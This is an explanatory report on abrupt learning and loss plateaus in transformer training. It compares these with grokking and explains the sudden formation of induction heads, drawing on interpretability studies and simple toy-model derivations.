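# Abrupt Learning and Loss Plateaus in Transformer Training

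## What is abrupt learning, and how does it differ from grokking?

Abrupt learning is a pattern in neural network training, best known in transformers, in which the model's error stays almost constant for a long time and then drops steeply within a short window, without any change to the data or settings. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where researchers know the right answer and can inspect the weights. Grokking also involves a delayed improvement, but in grokking the model fits its training examples early and only much later starts to get new examples right. The causes of the two patterns also differ, at least in part.

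### Loss, steps, tokens and attention

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in most of the experiments below, numbers and symbols. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training loss is a single number that measures how bad those probabilities are. It is usually cross-entropy, where the loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and ln 17, or about 2.83, when it guesses blindly among 17 equally likely symbols.

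At each training step, the optimiser (the update rule) computes the average loss on a batch of examples and shifts every weight in the network slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Many training setups add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step whether or not this lowers the loss.

Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, while the other layers work on one position at a time. For each position *i*, a head computes a weight for every position *j* it can read from, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The table of these weights is the head's attention map.

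Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, used a task in which the ideal attention map is easy to state. The model receives 16 numbers, each between 1 and 16. Its first output must repeat the first number, and each later output must be the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). If the inputs begin 5, 14, 9, the correct outputs begin 5, 2, 6. To produce the third output, the head needs to read only the second and third inputs. The attention map of their one-layer, one-head transformer showed this pattern after successful training, but showed nothing recognisable before the drop in loss.

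### A flat curve, then a drop

The loss in that experiment plateaued at a poor value and then fell rapidly to its optimum, while accuracy shot up. The learning rate was constant and there was no weight decay, so no change in the training setup coincided with the drop. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) had earlier reported the same curve in a larger model that fills in the missing entries of a matrix, where the drop came at about step 15,000 of 50,000. Abrupt learning means a long plateau in training loss followed by a sudden drop, with no change in the training procedure, regardless of what happens inside the model.

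Both experiments trained online, meaning that every step used a fresh batch of 256 randomly generated examples. The moving-sum task has 16^16 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, so the model practically never sees the same one twice. In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, a model can memorise the answers to individual examples, so training loss can diverge from test loss, which is the loss on examples the optimiser has not used. In online training, each batch is still new when the loss is computed, so the two losses are the same apart from sampling noise. During the plateau, the model has not yet found the rule, and it cannot be memorising examples because they practically never repeat.

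### Grokking: fitting first, generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the delay that gives the phenomenon its name. Their tasks were tables of operations such as division modulo 97. They replaced every number with an arbitrary symbol, so the model could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations containing it. They trained a two-layer transformer on a fixed, random half of the division table's 9,312 entries and held back the rest for validation. The model had about 400,000 weights, not counting its embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens).

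Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. At step 10,000, there would have been good reason to think that the model had only memorised the half of the table it was trained on.

The delay depended strongly on how much of the table was used for training. On a different task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was about 25–30% of the data, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves were closer together. The model never generalised on some operations within the training budget. One was *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where even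 training on 95% of the table was not enough.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a model during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one epoch (a full pass through the data) was also one step. The model generalised after around 10,000 epochs, and its weights turned out to implement a method based on rotations:

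1. For a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the embedding turns each input *a* into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, a point on a circle at an angle proportional to *a*.
2. The attention heads and the layer after them multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs and add or subtract the products, following the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry. The result is a new point on the circle, at the sum of the two angles.
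3. The output layer scores each candidate answer *c* by a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. At wrong answers the waves disagree and largely cancel.

The main model used five of these key frequencies. Four runs with other seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) used three or four each, and the sets differed between runs. Ablation, which means removing a component to measure its effect, provides evidence that the model works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed all frequencies except the key ones from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the directions that carry the key frequencies from the model's internal activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than a uniform guess.

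Knowing the mechanism made it possible to build progress measures, which are quantities computed inside the model that change gradually before the visible improvement. One is restricted loss, the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the outputs. Another is excluded loss, the training loss when only those frequencies are removed. A model that has only memorised the training data hardly needs the key frequencies, so its excluded loss should stay low.

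For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell together with training loss as the model memorised the training data. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were flat, but excluded loss climbed and restricted loss started to fall. The model was giving the same answers on its training data, but increasingly used rotation to compute them. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the sum of squared weights fell sharply as the memorised solution disappeared. The general method was therefore in place well before test accuracy improved, and the sudden improvement came mostly from the removal of memorised material that had been spoiling the answers on unseen pairs.

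Both measures are limited because they use key frequencies identified from the finished model. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this by computing excluded loss for all 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest, but it still applies only to modular addition.

They also varied the amount of data. With 60% or more of the pairs in training, training and test loss fell sharply together some way into training, with no gap between them. On this task, adding data turns a grokking curve into one much closer to abrupt learning.

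### What sets the delay

Grokking does not always require weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin, even though in their other experiments it cut the data needed by more than half compared with most alternatives. But the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any pressure towards simpler solutions).

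*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves a linear model in which weight decay does determine how long generalisation takes. Once the model has fitted its data, some combinations of weights can change without altering any training prediction, so only weight decay shrinks them. When the decay is weak, the time to generalise scales as $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, where η is the learning rate, λ the strength of weight decay and β the momentum (how much of one update carries into the next), so halving the weight decay doubles the time. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the same inverse dependence on learning rate and weight decay across 293 runs on modular arithmetic and parity tasks. In a small causal test in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), freezing either the overall size of the weights or the weight decay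 after memorisation prevented grokking in all six runs, while all three untouched runs grokked.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive a delay that needs no weight decay. Their model classifies examples from one weak but perfectly reliable feature, of strength ε, mixed with hundreds of features of pure noise. With almost as many noise features as examples (360 against 400 in one experiment), chance correlations let the model fit most of the training labels quickly. The weight on the reliable feature grows far more slowly, over a time of order 1/ε, and test accuracy has to wait for it. Weight decay can even do harm here. The weight on the reliable feature, scaled so that 1 is full reliance, settles at

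$$\theta_* = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right),$$

where *q* measures how much of the labels the noise leaves unexplained. If λ reaches ε*q*, the feature drops out and the model never generalises. This is a two-part toy model, a long way from a transformer, but it is enough to refute the claim that grokking always requires weight decay.

*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) also complicates the simplest explanation of how weight decay affects grokking. From 23,926 starting points in 70 runs, Lin and Wang raised or lowered weight decay for a short pulse, restored it and recorded when the model eventually generalised. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no stable order. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger pulses reliably brought generalisation forward and reductions delayed it. Yet in the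 30 runs on their main task, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its starting level throughout the plateau, so weight decay cannot have affected the timing by slowly shrinking the network as a whole.

I would not expect one formula to cover all of this.

 

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises the possibility that "grokking" covers several distinct mechanisms that look alike, and the conflicting results on weight decay are consistent with this. Grokking also occurs in a narrow range of settings. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have produced it outside algorithmic data only by greatly increasing the size of the network's initial weights.

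### The two side by side

Gopalani and Hu distinguish abrupt learning from grokking by the training data, since grokking needs a fixed dataset and their own runs never repeat an example. The other differences mostly follow from that one.

| | Abrupt learning (online runs) | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Flat curve | Training and test loss together | Test accuracy, long after training accuracy has peaked |
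| Data | New examples at every step | A fixed set, repeated many times |
| Memorisation | No role | Usually comes first and hides the general solution |
| Weight decay | Absent from both main experiments | Often speeds up generalisation; essential in some set-ups, absent in others |
| Hidden progress | Share of attention on the relevant inputs rises before the drop | Restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises before test loss drops |

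Abrupt learning and grokking can overlap. *Noise-Driven Escape* includes a linear network, trained on sparse data, that was too simple to memorise its sample. Its training error plateaued, with test error well above it, until both fell abruptly. The network showed both the train–test gap of grokking and the flat training curve of abrupt learning.

### Change over training and change over scale

A third kind of suddenness appears when performance is plotted against model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Each point on such a graph is a different model, usually at the end of its training, so the graph cannot show whether any single model learned the ability suddenly. Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or come from the choice of metric (*Agentic Large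 Language Models*, 2026).

Scale and training time interact. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the training of Pythia, an open family of language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, individual models improved abruptly, at times that varied widely between seeds. Larger models improved earlier on average. By the final step, 143,000, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes had made this abrupt improvement, but some of the smaller ones had not. Someone comparing only the finished models would see an ability that appears with scale, and would miss that part of the effect of scale was to change when a sudden gain happened during training.

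### Plateaus from unstable optimisation

A plateau doesn't always mean that a model is gradually learning an algorithm, because a short warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak, can also cause one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, produced plateaus this way in language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters. With a 16-step warmup, the loss fell quickly and then stalled around the end of the warmup at every peak learning rate they tried. Higher peak rates also produced larger loss spikes.

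They attribute this to the shape of the loss surface. Early in training, it curves very steeply in some directions, and an update that is too large overshoots. In their simplified analysis, training is stable only while the learning rate stays below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature after allowing for the optimiser's rescaling of the updates. Near that limit, the guaranteed reduction in loss per step is close to zero. The surface flattens as training continues, so the same learning rate no longer causes overshooting.

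The remedy is a longer warmup, with a length roughly proportional to the peak learning rate over most of the range they tested. If a longer warmup removes a plateau early in a run, the cause was probably instability rather than an algorithm the model had yet to learn.

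## Why do induction heads appear suddenly?

The formation of induction heads is the best-studied sudden gain in language models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. It works only as part of a circuit, and the leading explanation for its sudden appearance is that each part of the circuit is almost useless until the others work. The direct evidence for this explanation comes from two-layer models trained on artificial tasks. In large language models, researchers have mostly observed when induction heads form without testing why they form suddenly.

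### The circuit, on a paragraph of Harry Potter

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate the circuit with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which "The Dursleys" appears several times. Their models read this phrase as four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the model has already read the phrase once and has now reached "The Durs" again. Two attention heads in different layers combine to predict "leys":

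1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. At the first "The Dursleys", the position of "leys" now also carries a record of "urs".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with the copied records at all earlier positions. The record at "leys" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "leys" to the output, which raises the probability of that token.

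The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by showing their models random token sequences, each repeated once, where knowing English doesn't help. The simplest induction heads match only the preceding token, but many loosely match several preceding tokens. That helps in this passage, where "urs" also occurs in "Mrs Dursley", with a different ending.

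Copying what came next earlier in the text sometimes gives the wrong prediction. Both times "Mrs" had appeared in the passage, "Dursley" came next, so a model that copies will predict "Dursley" again when it reaches "Mrs Potter" for the first time. As induction heads formed, predictions of the repeated token "leys" improved sharply, but predictions of "Potter" got worse, which a general improvement in the model's English would not explain.

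A standard one-layer model cannot build this circuit. How strongly a head attends to a position depends on the information stored there, and before any attention layer has run, the position of "leys" contains no information about "urs".

### The phase change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training, with one run per model. Some were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had only attention layers. Others were full-scale language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They also performed more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads.

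Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the current input to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference is larger when the model gains more from the text in between.

Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training, at almost the same level in small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no comparable rise.

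Induction heads appeared in a phase change, a short window of training in which behaviour and internal structure change together. This was not abrupt learning in the strict sense, because a language model's overall loss is already falling before the window begins. The loss averages over many kinds of prediction, so the new ability appeared in it only as a small bump, where the loss briefly fell faster.

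The training schedule does not explain the timing well. In the small models, the learning rate warmed up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their phase change at roughly 1–3 billion tokens. But one-layer models on the same schedule had no phase change.

Olsson and colleagues then made the circuit easier to build. An attention head scores each earlier position *j* by comparing a vector from the current position with a vector from position *j*, called the key. In their "smeared key" models, each head could blend neighbouring keys:

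$$k_j \;\rightarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The key at "leys" can now include "urs" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier. Making the circuit easier to form changed when in-context learning appeared, so a coincidence in timing is much less likely.

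The ablations are even stronger evidence, but they cover only the small models. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers (which process each position separately). The heads' contribution is harder to measure in these models because MLP layers can combine the outputs of several heads.

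Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, most at doubling intervals. Two changes can easily seem simultaneous at that resolution. They could also share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits.

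### How much in-context learning do they explain?

Olsson and colleagues nevertheless hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too. Part of their case was that some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass the copying test on random tokens and also match more abstract patterns. One linked words to their translations. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but provide little evidence of how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

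Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function vector heads are attention heads whose output compactly represents the task a prompt demonstrates. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts with ten worked examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the head's averaged output. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head was carrying information about the task.

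Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each did not overlap. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other, so simply ablating induction heads removes some function vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by leaving the top function vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

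With this control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy (the share of correct answers after a few worked examples) only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects.

Much of the apparent conflict with the earlier study comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. Their results don't contradict the findings on small models, but they are strong evidence against the idea that induction heads directly carry out most few-shot learning in large, fully trained models.

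Induction heads might still help such models learn. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many of them had started as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism gives the model a starting point for the more complex one. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still develop.

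In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) intervened during training by changing the data. They estimated how strongly each training sample pushed the weights of a chosen head towards induction behaviour. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, blocking or repeating the most influential samples, which made up at most 10% of the total. Blocking these samples delayed induction heads and weakened in-context learning, while repeating them strengthened both. Blocking or repeating random samples had no such effect.

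This supports a causal link, but only for in-context learning measured by loss, and only in small models. The intervention may have affected more than induction heads. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless repeated strings, which could also teach a model other ways to use earlier text.

### A plateau at log 2

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies the sudden formation of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. The inputs include images from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence contains one character and its label, a different character and its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to give that character's label. Labels are random in each sequence, so the model cannot learn a fixed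 label for each character.

Most runs used 50 characters and five labels. Guessing equally among all five labels would give a loss of log 5, about 1.61. The loss instead settled at log 2, about 0.69, because the model divided its probability equally between the two labels in the sequence. It had learned to limit its predictions to those two labels, but not to match the correct one to the final character.

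The loss then dropped quickly to near zero and accuracy reached 99.99%, just as induction heads formed. The learning rate was constant, so this was abrupt learning in the strict sense. The model also solved sequences with characters and label pairs it had not seen in training, which rules out simple memorisation.

Several induction heads formed, and they were largely redundant. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy with all other second-layer heads switched off, and the others together did about as well without it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher who ablated one head at a time could wrongly conclude that most of them did nothing. The extra heads did speed up learning. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one active second-layer head, it still learned the task, but the loss dropped later.

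### Clamping the parts of the circuit

To find out which parts of a model are slow to learn, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which means holding chosen internal activations at set values throughout training to see how the rest of the model learns. For example, they could force a head to attend perfectly to the previous token from the first step. If the plateau disappears when some parts already work, then having to learn those parts helped cause it. Ablating a trained model can't show this, because it only shows which parts the model uses.

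They clamped activations because copying weights from a trained model was unreliable. Models trained with different seeds store the same information in different internal directions, so a first layer from one run does not work with the second layer of another.

| Working from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
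| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Previous-token copying | Matching; copying the label out | Plateau, then a sharper drop of about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label out | Previous-token copying; matching | Small plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Copying the label out | Smooth exponential fall |
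| Previous-token copying and copying the label out | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits produce the sudden drop in loss: copying the previous token, matching the query to the right earlier position, and copying the label to the output. Researchers had already suspected that the first two interact, but copying the label had seemed too easy to matter.

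Singh and colleagues found that the model's ability to copy labels improved smoothly when matching worked from the start of training. Snapshots of an ordinary run would have hidden this, because copying seemed to emerge in a jump even when they made matching perfect in each snapshot. In an ordinary run, copying the right label brings little benefit until the model can find that label by matching, so training hardly strengthens copying before then.

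Clamping also explains why some datasets delay the drop in loss. With more character classes, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying the label, and with more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model, so the two delays would have looked alike without clamping.

### Why multiplied parts produce a plateau

Singh and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy model in which three vectors must multiply together to match a target. A version with single numbers shows the effect more simply. The figures below were calculated for this report and are not results from their paper.

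Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the strength of the three subcircuits, and let the loss be

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

The circuit works fully when *abc* = 1. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, *a* changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc,$$

and the other two follow the same pattern. Each factor therefore grows at a speed set by the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, that product is only 0.0001.

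The product *abc* takes about 98 time units to reach 0.1 and about 2 more to reach 0.9. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.41 in the first period and to 0.005 in the second. At time 50, each factor has doubled to 0.02, but *abc* is still 0.000008. The factors grow throughout the plateau, but their product is too small to noticeably reduce the loss.

With two factors instead of three, the times are about 3.5 and 2.2. With one factor left to learn and the others held at 1, the equation becomes *da*/*dt* = 1 − *a*, and the loss falls exponentially from the start. The plateau disappears, much as it did when Singh and colleagues clamped two of the three subcircuits.

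The starting values also matter much more with three factors. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 lengthens the first period about tenfold, to nearly 1,000 units, compared with an increase from 3.5 to 5.8 with two factors. This is because the point where all factors are zero is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Singh and colleagues prove this for their vector version. A small step ε away from the saddle can lower the loss only in proportion to ε³ with three factors, compared with ε² with two.

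Real subcircuits do not grow together as *a*, *b* and *c* do. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified a two-layer transformer until 19 numbers described everything it could learn on a similar labelling task. Three of these numbers accounted for the induction head, one for each subcircuit, and training only those three gave almost the same loss curve.

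The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the three parts always emerge in the same order. Output comes first, because untrained attention averages everything in the context, and that average includes the right label. Matching comes next, guided by a weak signal from each item at the position of its label. Once both have formed, the gradient on previous-token attention becomes strong, and this last part forms quickly.

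In this proof, all the weights start at zero. The model with *a*, *b* and *c* would never leave zero, but the transformer can because its untrained attention already passes on a little useful information. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found similar weak pushes in a task where the model predicts the next state of a random process. During the plateau, the model uses how often each state has occurred but not the order of the states.

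The main interaction in their simplified model is again a product, this time of matching and previous-token attention. The product alone would not determine whether both strengthen or both become negative. Small regularities in the data do. For example, the process is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state slightly reduces the loss. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity, previous-token attention grew more slowly at first, because only its interaction with matching still drove it. Once both parts are strong enough, small further changes sharply concentrate the attention weights, and the loss drops.

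When the training data came from fewer than about 94 different processes, the model started memorising those processes instead of building an induction head.

### Steady accumulation

If weak pushes build up the circuit throughout the plateau, the drop needs no special data to trigger it. Experiments by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. In Pythia-14M, samples that strongly influenced induction heads were spread evenly over the training steps they analysed, not clustered at the transition. When they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400–1,500, as the heads were emerging, with influential samples from earlier or later in training, all the replacements worked better than random samples.

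Induction heads kept developing even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples in that window. The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence, but blocking or repeating influential samples mainly changed how fast the heads formed, and the models eventually reached similar induction scores.

Chen and colleagues describe this as steady accumulation, followed by a phase change once the model has seen enough tokens. They also sped it up with artificial data. An AI model extracted repetitive patterns from the influential samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10–16% in four Pythia models by the end of the training interval. But they calculated influence only for a stretch of training around the transition, and did not retrain any model above 160 million parameters.

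## What is the model doing while the loss is flat?

In the small models that researchers have studied most closely, the loss goes flat once the model has learned the easy part of its task. On the rest, it gives a default answer, such as zero or the same symbol repeated. Meanwhile, its attention shifts towards the inputs that matter, but this has little effect on the loss until late in the plateau. Attention seems to be the slowest part to learn, but recent theory suggests that it can barely start learning until the output weights have made some progress.

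### Copying a matrix before completing it

The default answer is easy to see in the matrix task of Gopalani and colleagues. They trained a four-layer BERT model, a transformer that reads its whole input at once, to fill in 7 × 7 matrices with about 30% of the entries hidden. The matrices have rank 2, so every row is a combination of the same two rows. Such a matrix can be specified with only 24 numbers, and on average about 34 of its 49 entries are visible, so the visible entries usually determine the hidden ones.

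Each entry is the sum of two products, $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2$, where all four numbers are random values between −1 and 1. Each value has variance 1/3, so each product has variance 1/9 and the sum has variance 2/9. The average entry is zero, so a model that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222. At step 4,000, long before the drop near step 15,000, the measured error was 0.2236 on hidden entries and about 0.0003 on visible entries.

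The model was copying its input and treating the marker for a hidden entry as zero. When Gopalani and colleagues replaced that marker with the symbol for 0.44, the model's output at those positions was almost exactly 0.44. The model also copied random matrices with no low-rank structure.

Attention did not help the model during the plateau. Forcing every head to attend equally to all positions left the error on hidden entries at 0.2236. By the end of training, that error had fallen to 0.0128, and the same ablation raised it to 0.2183, almost back to the plateau level. The model's output for visible entries stayed fairly accurate under this ablation, with an error of 0.0037. The model had kept its copying method and added a second method that depends on attention.

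The attention maps changed accordingly. After the drop, some heads attended to entries in the same row as the one being predicted, and others to entries in its column. Nine heads in the second and third layers mostly ignored hidden entries or picked out the one visible entry in a row. Ablating all nine together raised the total error about 13-fold.

The embeddings for numbers were already arranged by sign and size before the loss dropped, which is enough for copying. The embeddings for positions grouped by column only after the drop.

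Exactly how the model computes the hidden entries is still unclear. Gopalani and colleagues compared it with nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method that looks for a matrix consistent with the visible entries that has the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values and serves as a tractable substitute for rank. The method's total error was about 0.012, against 0.004 for BERT, and BERT's solutions had a larger nuclear norm, so BERT was not using this method. BERT's lower error may come partly from training on one particular kind of matrix. In most tests with other ranks and numbers of rows, the two performed about equally well.

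### Repeated answers in the moving sum

Gopalani and Hu found a similar split in their moving-sum task. The first output is the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, so inputs beginning 5, 14, 9, 3 should give outputs beginning 5, 2, 6, 12. During the plateau, a typical answer would look more like 5, 7, 7, 7. The model quickly gets the first output right because it only has to copy one number.

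Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of the model's outputs were identical to the next output. In the correct answers, this happens only about 6% of the time. The untrained model rarely repeated outputs, so the repetition came from training.

The internal states at different output positions became similar too. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse and measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity between output positions, excluding the first, rose to about 0.95. The collapse appeared after the attention layer but not before it, which suggests that attention was delivering nearly the same mixture of information to every position.

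The easy part differs between tasks:

| Task | What the model can do during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a sequence | Give the first total, which is just the first input |
| Reordering a sequence as instructed | Copy the right symbols in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | Give the final carry, 0 or 1 |

Repeated symbols in the training answers do not explain the model's tendency to repeat symbols. In the running-total task, neighbouring symbols in the correct output are never equal. The model did not produce long runs of one symbol on this task, but it still used only a few different symbols, and the similarity between its internal states reached 0.8. Repetition may be the easiest thing to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a model to output the first input over and over, its loss had no noticeable plateau.

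### Changing attention changes the plateau

Between steps 50 and 150 of the moving-sum run, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the relevant inputs rose clearly. Repetition and similarity between internal states decreased over the same period. Like the progress measures for grokking, this share measures progress that does not show in the loss, but computing it requires knowing the right attention map.

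To test whether attention was slowing the model's learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at the relevant positions by a constant throughout training. Multiplying by 10 shortened the plateau and lowered the peak similarity from about 0.95 to 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened both the plateau and the period in which the model repeated itself.

In another experiment, the model started with its final attention weights and embeddings, and the plateau disappeared when the remaining layers were trained from scratch. Starting with the final MLP layer or the final embeddings instead left a substantial plateau.

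Baherwani and colleagues got the same result on a different task, in which each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model first has to infer which of 256 rules produced the sequence. Longer rows greatly lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they nudged attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. Changing the number of rules did not affect how long the plateau lasted, so the main difficulty was finding the right cells.

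These experiments show that attention affects the length of the plateau, but they don't show that representation collapse does, because changing attention changed both the collapse and the plateau. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence against collapse as a general cause. It compares ordinary training with direct feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random connections. On one synthetic task, the model stayed near a constant answer for about as long under ordinary training as under direct feedback alignment, even though its representations did not fully collapse under ordinary training.

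### The same signs in language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for collapse in early snapshots of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model generated eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions. The average similarity between the internal states for these tokens was 0.4–0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers repeated a single token, such as a line break.

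In OLMo-2 7B, another open language model, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest snapshot available, and fell to 0.43 by step 600. Such a brief collapse is unlikely to explain abilities that appear suddenly much later in training. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in these models, so their results show that the symptoms occur at scale but not that slow attention learning causes them.

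### Why attention learns slowly

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) explains the delay with a task simple enough to analyse. The input is a sequence of *T* random vectors of *d* numbers each, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model has to learn both to attend to the last vector and to apply the function.

Under their assumptions, two numbers describe the model's progress. One is *w*, which measures how far the output weights have moved towards the correct function. The other is Δ*a*, the difference between the attention score of the last position and that of any other. The share of attention on the last position is

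$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a}}.$$

Both numbers start at zero, so every position gets an equal share, 1/*T*. Near the start, they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

At first, attention does not change, because attending to the right vector does not help until the output weights can use it. The output weights start learning slowly, because the right vector makes up only 1/*T* of the mixture they receive. As *w* grows, attention starts to shift towards the right vector. This strengthens the signal for *w*, which in turn speeds up the shift in attention. As in the product model of induction heads, each part learns slowly while the other is weak.

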